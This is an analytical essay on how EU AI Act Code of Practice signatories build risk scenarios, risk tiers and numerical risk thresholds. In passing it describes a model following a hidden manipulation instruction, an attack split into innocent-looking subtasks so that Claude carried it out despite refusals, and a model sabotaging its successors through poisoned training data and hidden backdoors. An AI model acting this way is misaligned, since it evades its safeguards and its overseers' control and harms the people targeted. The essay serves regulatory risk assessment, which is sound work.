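The scenario depends on two model properties, the ability to persuade people individually and a tendency to follow a hidden instruction. The harm reaches Union level because the group can copy the service across borders and the election is for an EU institution. The chain of events could break if the model refuses the instruction, users ignore the remarks, or the service never becomes popular.

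Testing the scenario requires a controlled study with human participants. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to talk to the model with the hidden instruction, talk to the same model without it, or read a leaflet with the same message. The comparison with the leaflet would show how much the model adds to the effect of the message itself. Researchers would measure what people say they believe and what they do, such as whether they sign up for a voting reminder, and check again some weeks later. The study would use a made-up local vote to avoid influencing a real one, and the researchers would tell participants afterwards what had happened.

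A cheaper test would count how often the model uses manipulative tactics, which shows whether it goes along with the group's plan. But in a study whose abstract OpenTrain reposted, this frequency did not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded, so the provider needs to measure both frequency and success. Because results may not carry over from one country to another, it should run the human study in several member states. The chairs consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but a study with follow-up interviews in several languages would probably take much longer.

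### What usage data can add

Providers can learn how many people use the chatbot only after its release. The taskforce discussed such usage data at its next meeting, on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office presented ways that usage analysis can support monitoring and systemic risk assessment, as a complement to tests before release.

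Usage data are especially useful for checking the assumptions behind a scenario. A provider may have assumed most people would use its model for programming. If its records show that hundreds of thousands of people talk to the model every night about their relationships, the provider needs new manipulation scenarios, even if the model has not changed. The Code's suggested methods include logs that protect users' privacy, reports from users, and searches of public forums for patterns of misuse.

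The energy-bill chatbot shows the limits of such data. A provider has to monitor the model in the systems it offers itself, but this chatbot belongs to someone else. If the group uses the model through the provider's interface, the provider can see the traffic, though each conversation may look harmless. If the group runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, the provider may see nothing and would have to rely on complaints, journalists or outside researchers.

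### The AI Office's own scenarios

The Commission is also paying for its own risk scenarios. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that it opened a €9 million tender in May 2025. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Four match the specified risks, a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth is for software and methods to test models that act as agents.

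The tasks for the first five lots are similar. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and corresponding thresholds. They then develop evaluation tools that the Commission keeps private, which makes it harder for a provider to train its model to pass them. They also fit existing public tests into the framework, write a standard procedure and reporting template, carry out complex evaluations on request, and brief the Office on new developments.

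*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names the team that will work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads it together with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. FAR.AI also does adversarial testing as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the Commission has hired METR, a research institute that tests models for dangerous abilities, to work on loss of control. The article also mentions contracts with EquiStamp, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, and Epoch AI, which tracks developments in the field. The consultancy Technopolis Group is responsible for the sociotechnical work, with partners including the research organisation TNO and Algorithm Audit, and expects to continue until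 the end of 2028.

The sociotechnical lot is the most surprising, because no risk of that name is among the four that every signatory must assess. The AI Office is therefore developing scenarios in an area where a provider might have decided it has nothing to assess. Measure 3.3 of the Code gives those scenarios some force by requiring signatories to use relevant information from the Office in their risk modelling. Signatories don't have to adopt the scenarios, but they would find it hard to justify ignoring them.

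The pool of experts is small, however. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, all of which have signed the Code. EquiStamp works on weapons risks as well as loss of control, and Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code. The Commission presumably wanted them for this experience, and it's hard to see who else could do the work. But if the same few organisations help both the companies and the regulator identify risks, both may miss the same ones.

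### Slow harms and interacting agents

People find it easier to write a scenario about a criminal with a plan than about a gradual change that nobody intended. Event trees and fault trees reinforce this habit because they require a distinct event. An event tree needs a starting event, and slanted AI advice has none, because no single answer does noticeable harm. A fault tree needs a top event, the failure whose causes it traces, but public opinion does not become distorted on any particular day. Slow harms can therefore be left out before anyone has judged how serious they are.

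Interactions among AI agents are a different problem because they can cause harm even when every component works as intended. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use purchasing agents built on the same model. One agent reads about a possible drug shortage and orders extra stock. Others detect the falling supply and do the same, until there is a real shortage. Each agent acted sensibly for its own hospital, so testing one agent alone would reveal no fault. An ordinary fault tree is also poorly suited to this case because it cannot represent a loop in which an effect feeds back into its cause.

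Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, collect real cases with a similar structure. Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to each other, and prices rose without any explicit agreement. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. These systems were not general-purpose models, so the cases show that the mechanism is real but are weak evidence of how often it will occur with today's agents. There is also some evidence from simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a water supply. Their interactions used up the resource faster and led to collapse.

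The same article describes a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split the operation into tasks that each looked innocent and had the company's model Claude carry them out. A scenario in which someone openly asks for attack code would lead to the wrong test, because the model could refuse every such request and still carry out most of an attack like this one.

The law may share this weakness. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes models have clear boundaries at release and fairly stable risks afterwards. The paper starts from an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. A later version with better oversight did much better in the company's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its good results in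 one setting had not predicted what would happen in another.

The chairs considered these problems, and their list of risk sources includes collusion and conflict between models, as well as interactions with other AI systems. Signatories must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour that no scenario describes. The gap is more in how the work is divided, because each provider assesses the risks from its own model. The hospital shortage might involve agents from four companies, none of which caused it alone.

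One easy remedy is to use the Code's list of sources as a checklist. For each of the 37 sources, the provider would either point to a scenario that involves it or write down why the source was left out. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends using taxonomies to organise risks in this way. The checklist would reveal an omission such as interacting agents, but not a harm missing from the list.

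Another approach described in the same review, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from controls instead of failures. Engineers work backwards from an unwanted state and ask how the existing controls could fail to prevent it. In the hospital example, they would ask what limits total orders when many agents buy at once, and find that nothing does. This approach suits interactions better than a fault tree because it can identify problems that arise without any part breaking. However, it takes more work, and the review only encourages its use, while recommending bow ties.

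For slow harms, providers need information from the people affected. The chairs suggest surveys, interviews and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups, though signatories can choose other methods. A yearly survey of the same users could show a gradual change in opinions that would not be visible in any single conversation, as long as there is a comparison group of people who do not use the model.

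Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want changes to incident reporting. They were commenting on draft guidance under Article 73, which concerns high-risk AI systems and not the Code, but their proposals would help here too. They propose that reports cover interactions between systems and harms that build up over several occurrences, and that users, researchers and whistleblowers have confidential ways to submit them. This would work for slow harms, where a report in the second year can still prevent most of the damage, but it would be too late for an event like the Flash Crash. For such events, they cite legal experts who want automatic circuit breakers that can stop a system.

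Providers could also test many agents together in a simulated market or hospital network before release. A company can do this with copies of its own model, but it would need its competitors' help to reproduce the mix of models in real use. The AI Office is better placed to test such a mix because it has the power to evaluate any provider's general-purpose model. The sixth lot of its tender covers "agentic interaction", which could include tests with several companies' models at once, although the notice doesn't mention such tests.

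## How do risk tiers separate acceptable from unacceptable risk?

After a provider writes its scenarios and tests its model, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice uses risk tiers for this. A tier is a level of risk that the provider describes in advance, usually by what a model can do, and matches with safeguards. A model can reach a tier and still be acceptable if the safeguards are good enough.

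### What Measure 4.1 requires

In Measure 4.1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they have identified. The tiers must be measurable and describe the model's capabilities. They can also include its propensities, an estimate of the risk or another suitable metric. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.

In an invented example, a provider defines three tiers for cyber offence. In the first, the model can explain known software flaws. In the second, it can find and exploit a new flaw with guidance from an experienced person. In the third, it can break into a company's network and lock the files without help. If tests put a new model in the second tier, the provider meets the condition that at least one tier has not been reached. But the tiers are not yet measurable. The provider still has to choose test attacks, decide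 how much the person may help, and set how often the model must succeed. Otherwise it could decide what counts as reaching a tier after seeing the results.

Providers must define at least one tier that their models haven't reached, so they have to think about the next tier before their models get there. When a model reaches the highest tier, the provider has to add another above it. A careless provider could set the new tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which gives the AI Office grounds to object, but it doesn't say how far apart they should be.

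Providers also have to fix their tiers before release, in the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory explains how it manages systemic risk. The signatory must confirm this framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Henry Papadatos, who commented on the Code during the drafting, counts this among its advances in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). A company has to decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, and can no longer leave this to its discretion around the time of release, when it may have announced a date and every week of delay costs money.

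Signatories can change their tiers by updating their frameworks, so a provider could raise the threshold for a tier because its newest model is about to reach it. The provider would have to record the change and the reason in a changelog, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The Office would therefore learn of the change only after the provider had made it.

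Signatories must then describe how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why using them this way ensures that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a provider plans to check users' identities and block requests for attack code once a model reaches the second tier. It must explain why, with those two safeguards in place, a model that can exploit new flaws poses an acceptable risk to hospitals. It isn't enough to say that the model is still below the third tier. The provider's report to the AI Office on each model must contain this reasoning in detail, along with the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, such as someone publishing a reliable way to get around the block on attack code.

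The provider has to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and also whether the overall systemic risk is. A model could fall just short of the next tier for cyber offence, weapons and manipulation all at once, and a provider that assessed each risk separately would accept all three. The chairs do not prescribe a method for adding up the risks.

Tiers based on capability do not suit every risk. In the recruitment example, the bias against foreign-sounding names is a tendency of the model, not a capability. For such a risk, Measure 4.1 allows "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria". The provider could send the model thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and set a maximum for the average difference in score. The four specified risks, however, always need tiers.

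### How the "unacceptable" tier disappeared

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to label a tier as unacceptable for each of the four risks, but the final text does not. The draft defined an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" as one at which the risk is unacceptable, "particularly in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations". That qualification made the name confusing, because a model could reach an unacceptable tier and still be acceptable with strong safeguards.

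The chairs gave two partial examples, which they said only illustrated the structure. For cyber offence, a model would reach the unacceptable tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, and do so for no more than human experts would cost. Before a model reached that tier, its provider would need security at level SL4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which rates how well a company protects its models from theft. The chairs added that such security did not yet exist. For loss of control, a model would reach the unacceptable tier if it sabotaged later models by poisoning their training data and hiding backdoors in code. In this case, the provider was supposed to keep its model from ever reaching the tier.

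| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that need tiers | The four selected risks, optional for others | Every identified risk, unless tiers do not suit it and it is not one of the four |
| Basis of a tier | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes, scenarios, expected harm, risk estimates or a combination | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
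| Tier that every set must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
| What the provider must justify | Its choice of each tier, including the link to a harmful outcome | How its use of the tiers keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable |
| If safeguards are insufficient | Conditions for not proceeding, and steps for stopping and falling back on another model | No going ahead until the risk is acceptable, with restriction, withdrawal or recall as necessary |

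The final text is stricter in some respects. Tiers are now the normal method for every identified risk, so a provider that wants to use another method for the risk of discrimination must show why tiers are unsuitable. The provider must also explicitly consider the overall risk.

The final text makes it harder than the third draft did to find the level of risk at which a company would stop. Under the third draft, anyone with access to a company's framework could have looked up its unacceptable tier for cyber offence. Under the final text, a company can define tiers that each add more safeguards, without ever naming a capability it would refuse to release. Measure 4.2 still forbids the company to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable, but whether it is depends on the company's argument about its safeguards.

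A decent reason for the change is that labelling a capability unacceptable in itself was bound to mislead, since acceptability also depends on the model's safeguards and who can use it. A more serious problem is that the final text drops the third draft's requirement for providers to show how each tier related to a harmful outcome, for instance through a scenario. Under the final text, providers only have to justify their use of the tiers as a whole, so a provider could set a tier at a convenient test score and say little about what an attacker could do at that score.

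One draft earlier, the chairs had also dropped the second draft's requirement that tiers be on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", because it contradicted the freedom they gave signatories to define tiers in different ways. As a result, tier 2 at one company need not correspond to tier 2 at another.

### What a written tier looks like

METR, an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities, has published a template that developers can adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The August version, for the final Code, describes a cyber tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own, at a cost comparable to or below that of human experts. Under METR's test, a model reaches this tier if, half the time, it can "solve offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours".

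Before developing a model in this tier, the company needs security at RAND's level SL3, which METR describes as enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced cyber abilities, and it could pass other users' cyber requests to a weaker model. The company also monitors for criminal use, bans offenders, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and filters the model's inputs and outputs.

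An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* followed the third draft and shows how much the wording matters. Its cyber entry, headed "Unacceptable systemic risk tier", set the threshold at attacks with the sophistication and scale of nation-state operations. The entry included no test score, but its scenarios included figures, such as a computer worm that causes $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. METR later replaced that range with "$X billion" for each company to fill in.

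| Cyber offence | Chairs' example, third draft | METR's earlier template | METR's August 2025 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line | Complete automation of attacks at the scale of a state organisation | Autonomous attacks with nation-state sophistication and scale | Autonomous damaging attacks |
| Cost condition | No more than human experts | Comparable to human experts or less | Comparable to human experts or less |
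| Test attached to the line | None | None | Half of challenges that take an expert eight hours |
| Security against theft | SL4, before the model reaches the tier | SL3, before development | SL3, before development |

The August threshold is easier to check and probably much lower. A model may solve many eight-hour challenges long before it can run a campaign like those of a state intelligence service. Because models improve quickly, a company that copied this tier in 2025 would probably need a higher one by now.

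Other parts of the template show how hard it is to write a tier at all. For manipulation, METR leaves the tier blank, with a reminder that companies should define a measurable one. It lists safeguards and two studies of persuasion that could help with testing, but no level at which the safeguards would begin. A company might run a controlled study and set the tier at the point where the model changes people's intentions more than a trained campaigner does. That tier would be measurable, but it would be little help in predicting the effects of the model talking to millions of people for a year.

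The weapons tier covers models whose guidance makes it significantly more likely that a non-expert could build or use a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Nobody can test this directly, so METR proposes comparing a model's scores with those of earlier models whose developers had, as a precaution, treated them as possibly that dangerous. Any mistakes those developers made in judging their models therefore carry over to the tier.

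In the November 2025 revision of its template, METR wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a provider that copied the template would still have to write most of the justification itself.

### Where the companies differ

The large developers had their own frameworks before the Code, with different structures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared several of them with the Code in November 2025. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from May, both before the chairs finished the Code in July. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 followed in September.

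The companies' frameworks differed in which risks they covered as well as where they set thresholds. When the Code came out, AI Frontiers reported that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four specified risks. Anthropic's policy lacked comprehensive risk management for cyber offence and did not address manipulation. Meta's framework left out loss of control. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory with a systemic-risk model to have, for each of the four risks, at least one tier that the model has not reached, so signatories can no longer choose which of the four to cover.

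A company can adapt an existing framework to the Code instead of writing a new one. At the end of July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Adapting a framework makes it easier for a company to keep its own categories, but doesn't make it easier to compare the company with its rivals.

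For cyber offence, one signatory could adopt the earlier METR line and another the August one. Suppose both then develop a model that solves eight-hour challenges but could not run a state-level campaign. The company using the August line would have to check users' identities before giving them the advanced cyber abilities. The company using the earlier line would not have reached its tier, so it could release the same abilities to everyone, including criminals, provided it could justify the risk.

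When a model reaches a risk tier, the company usually has to add safeguards. Both METR templates let a company develop and release a model that reaches the cyber tier once the company has put the listed protections in place. The Code also allows this if the company reassesses the model with those protections in place.

A tier becomes a reason to stop when the safeguard it requires does not exist. The chairs' cyber example would have had this effect, since nobody could meet SL4 at the time. METR's earlier template similarly required security at SL4 or above before the development of models that can automate much of AI research, and METR noted that such measures had yet to be developed. The August version requires only SL3 "or higher". A company could now go ahead with security that it knows how to build, so the safeguards deserve as much attention as the threshold.

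A developer can also stop too late. Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release, but AI Frontiers points out that the Act only regulates models that reach the EU market. A model that a company trains purely for its own research could therefore cross a loss-of-control tier without the Code applying to it.

### Forecasting the next tier

Some safeguards take many months to build, so a provider needs to know roughly when they will be required. For each risk that has tiers, the provider must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

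METR's template includes a form for forecasting when a company's models will pass their current risk tier. The company enters the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast, which might be four, eleven and thirty months. Those figures would mean a 10% chance of passing the tier within four months and a 50% chance within eleven. If better protection against theft takes a year to build, the company should start at once, because a model beyond the current tier will more likely than not arrive before the protection is ready.

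The forecast also matters under Measure 4.2, which requires a provider to act when it can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. A company that has predicted that its model will reach a new tier within months would find it hard to argue later that the model's abilities took it by surprise. This gives companies a reason to predict late dates.

The chairs narrowed this duty during drafting. In the third draft, they replaced forecasts of whole tiers with forecasts of the dangerous capabilities behind them, after stakeholders told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. That draft still called for a date for each capability-based tier that the company's models had not reached. The final text covers only the next tier up. The third draft also called for companies to refine and check their estimates over time, for example against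 historical trends. In the final text, signatories promise to make their best efforts to collect relevant information after release, and each model report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Providers may use forecasts they produce together. At the signatories' taskforce meeting in March 2026, participants discussed the AI Office's plan for anonymised forecasts across the industry. Release schedules are commercially sensitive, so a company may be more honest about its expectations if competitors cannot tell which forecast is its own. The Office would learn when the first company is likely to reach a dangerous capability, which matters more for public safety than when any particular company will reach it.

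The companies have no common scale, so if each predicts when it will reach its own next tier, the answers concern different events. One company's next tier may be something that another achieved last year, and an average of the two dates would mean nothing. The Office could solve this by asking every company about the same capability, such as METR's eight-hour challenges, whatever tiers each one uses. Anonymity is a smaller problem. The chairs assumed that only a few companies would have systemic-risk models, and with so few answers it may be easy to guess who gave the earliest date.

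### Is capability the right thing to measure?

The best argument for basing tiers on capability is that a provider can test what a model does before anyone outside the company has used it. If the Code had tied safeguards to actual harm, they would take effect only after people had been harmed. Providers cannot observe that harm in advance, and it depends on more than the model. For example, the number of hospitals criminals will attack next year depends on the criminals, the police and the quality of the hospitals' backups. Two teams can also test a model's capabilities separately and compare results, as long as they agree on the tasks.

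The weakness of defining tiers by capability is that the same capability can carry very different risks. Two models might both solve half of the eight-hour cyber challenges, which would put them in the same tier. One company offers its model to 200 security firms whose identity it has checked. The other publishes its model for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards, which makes it much more useful to a criminal. The risk from a model can also change while the model stays the same. If software companies use AI to fix flaws in their products faster, an ability to attack software that was dangerous in January may be less dangerous by December.

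Test scores only approximate a model's capability. METR warns in its template that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A test challenge has a known solution and a clear end, while an attacker has to find a target, stay hidden and get paid. AI Frontiers similarly criticizes existing company practice, which typically compares test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself.

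For loss of control, a model's tendencies may matter more than its capabilities. The chairs' example in the third draft was a model that sabotages its successors, whereas METR's August template uses one that "could sabotage" important work at the company. METR's version lets the company act earlier, while the model is still behaving well. But it treats a reliable model the same as one prone to sabotage if they have the same capabilities, so the safeguards may be far too heavy for the reliable model and too light for the other.

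The Code addresses part of this objection. Signatories must consider their estimate of each risk's probability and severity when deciding whether it is acceptable, and they can also build propensities and risk estimates into the tiers. The chairs had promised in their drafting principles to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". But capability is the only part of a tier that the final text makes compulsory, and a qualitative estimate such as "moderate" satisfies the rules on estimation. A company could therefore test capabilities thoroughly and add a cursory risk estimate at the end.

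Capability tiers are therefore a sensible way to decide when a provider needs stronger security or closer study of a model. They are less useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that also depends on access, safeguards and likely harm.

Letting each provider set its own threshold for unacceptable risk is harder to defend on technical grounds. AI Frontiers accepts that regulators would struggle to set standard thresholds for every risk while the field is so new, and the chairs wanted to leave companies room to improve their methods. Requiring a company to write down its reasoning at least makes its decisions easier to challenge, and Hugging Face welcomed the third draft's rules on acceptance criteria because they would make the process behind release decisions more transparent.

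The risk from the whole market depends heavily on the most permissive provider, since attackers can choose which model to use. The requirement that frameworks be state of the art could make companies' frameworks more alike, although the chairs wrote in the third draft that such frameworks need not be the most conservative available. The AI Office can compare the frameworks better than the public can because it receives them unredacted. It could ask all signatories to report results on one shared set of cyber tests alongside their own tiers. Companies would keep their different thresholds, and the Office could see which had set theirs unusually high.

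## Can the unacceptable level be stated as a number?

A capability tier determines when a provider adds safeguards, but doesn't specify how much risk of harm the provider will accept. A risk threshold does, by limiting the probability and severity of that harm. For example, a provider could decide that its model may add no more than €100 million a year to expected losses from cybercrime. A capability threshold for the same risk might be solving half of the hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours. Testers can check the capability threshold directly, but to check the risk threshold they also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

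Neither the Act nor the Code of Practice sets a number for the unacceptable level of systemic risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises Measure 3.4 of the Code as a duty to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code's chairs let signatories choose whether the estimate is quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A quantitative estimate gives numbers, such as a 2% chance of €500 million in damage. A semi-quantitative one gives ranges, such as 1–5% and €100 million to €1 billion. A qualitative one uses words such as "unlikely" and "severe". One provider may therefore report a 2% chance of harm while another calls harm "unlikely", and the AI Office then has to work out which estimate is higher.

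### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. First, a company or regulator decides how much risk is too much. It then builds a risk model that links capabilities to harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

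Suppose the limit is €100 million in losses a year. The risk model's estimate is €60 million in added losses for an AI that can solve eight-hour hacking challenges and €140 million for one that can solve sixteen-hour challenges. Checking users' identities would cut the second figure to €70 million. The company would set its capability threshold between eight and sixteen hours and require identity checks above it. Testers would only have to measure the capability. Setting thresholds this way would also restore the link between tiers and harm that the chairs dropped after the third draft.

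A common unit also helps a company compare risks and decide how to spend its safety budget. If the company sets its capability thresholds separately for cyberattacks and weapons, it may accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other without noticing. It can see the difference if it estimates both in expected deaths or euros.

Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to follow the number mechanically. They suggest that crossing a risk threshold could instead oblige the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests. They also noticed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance when few criminals have access to the model.

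Anyone setting a numerical limit must first decide which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. A limit on harm within twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but as Koessler and colleagues point out, it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

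### Limits in other industries

Several industries already have numerical limits on rare disasters.

| Field | Event | Limit or benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
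| Hazardous sites, Netherlands | Accident that kills at least 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Hazardous sites, Netherlands | Accident that kills at least 100 people | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Hazardous sites, Netherlands | Accident that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |

Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This method is hard to apply to AI because it requires the systems to fail independently. Three copies of the same model that check each other's answers probably share blind spots, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.

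The nuclear benchmark limits core-damage frequency, which is how often a reactor's fuel is expected to overheat and be seriously damaged. Core damage may not harm the public, because the containment building may still hold the radioactive material. Its frequency is easier to estimate than deaths because it doesn't depend on the wind or on how many people live nearby. The limit applies to each reactor separately, so if 400 reactors all operated exactly at the benchmark, one core would be damaged every 25 years on average. Similarly, if a limit applied to each AI model and many providers came close to it, the combined risk could be much higher than the limit for one model.

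According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the nuclear industry and its regulators combine probabilities with deterministic analysis, so an error in one probability doesn't remove every protection.

The traditional Dutch guideline sets a maximum yearly frequency of 0.001 divided by N² for accidents that kill at least N people. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times rarer, so one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as far worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each. The maximum was a guide value, and authorities could allow a site to exceed it if they gave reasons.

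This line quickly becomes unusable when extended to AI. For an attack that killed a million people, the permitted frequency would be once in a million billion years. No test or historical record could show that a model meets that limit.

The limits also differ widely between industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Others looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving.

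Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits. The maritime industry did so by borrowing a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and using company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery made with a model may be worth far more to society than the company earns from it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, while one below the lower limit needs no special justification. If the risk falls between the two, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This typically means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The principle comes from a 1974 British law on health and safety at work.

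Suppose a provider is in this middle range and could add a filter that prevents €4 million in expected losses a year. If the filter costs €5 million a year, the provider should still install it, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. If it costs €400 million, the provider can leave it out. The cost becomes grossly disproportionate somewhere between those figures, but the principle sets no exact threshold. Critics call it vague for this reason and worry that it discourages innovation. Its advantage over a single limit is that a provider can't stop improving safety as soon as its risk falls below the limit.

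### A cyber threshold worked through

An invented example shows what a provider would have to calculate. Criminals attack a certain type of hospital software 200 times a year, and 1% of the attempts, or two, succeed. Each successful attack causes €50 million in losses. The provider estimates that its new model would raise the success rate to 1.5%, or three successful attacks a year. The model would therefore add €50 million a year in expected losses. If the limit on added losses is €100 million a year, the model passes.

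The rise of half a percentage point is the least reliable figure in the calculation. Some experts might put it at 0.1 points and others at 2.

| Rise in success rate | Extra successful attacks per year | Extra expected loss per year | Compared with the €100 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.2 | €10 million | Below |
| 0.5 percentage points | 1 | €50 million | Below |
| 1 percentage point | 2 | €100 million | At the limit |
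| 2 percentage points | 4 | €200 million | Above |

The limit alone doesn't determine whether to release the model, because the plausible results lie on both sides of it. The provider also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to the lowest estimate, 40% to the middle one and 10% to the highest. The average is €45 million, well below the limit, but there is a 10% chance that the model adds €200 million a year. A provider that compares the average with the limit would release the model, while one that allows only a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would not.

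The model may increase the number of attacks as well as their success rate. If it makes attacks cheaper, criminals might try 300 times a year instead of 200. At a success rate of 1.5%, 4.5 attacks would succeed each year, 2.5 more than before. The added loss would be €125 million, even though the provider estimated the success rate correctly.

The provider's choice of baseline also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers increasingly judge marginal risk, the difference from some baseline, but use different baselines. If a rival's model has already raised the success rate to 1.4%, a provider can say that its own adds only 0.1 percentage points, or €10 million. Every later provider could do the same, and total losses could grow well past the limit without any one provider crossing it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly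 partly because they expect their competitors to do so.

### Quantitative models of cyber risk

SaferAI, which is also part of the team working on weapons risks for the Commission, has tried a much more detailed version of this calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack to estimate the expected yearly loss in dollars. An AI that raised all four factors by 20% would roughly double that loss.

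The team divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed the attacker must succeed at every step. They first used past incidents and other data to estimate the losses when attackers had no significant help from AI. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. This links a test score to an estimate of harm, as Koessler and colleagues' second step requires.

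Getting the estimates took a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small companies, which could require 50 estimates from each of them. For the other models, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range of total losses.

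With the best AI available in October 2025, expected losses exceeded the baseline in seven of nine scenarios. They rose most for phishing, partly because AI can write convincing personal messages and collect information about victims. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage all contributed to the increases, but none was the main cause across all the scenarios. A provider that measured only one of them could therefore miss much of the risk.

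Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools of that time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also much narrower than the baseline's, which removed some rare and very expensive outcomes from the average. Part of the fall is therefore probably due to the method.

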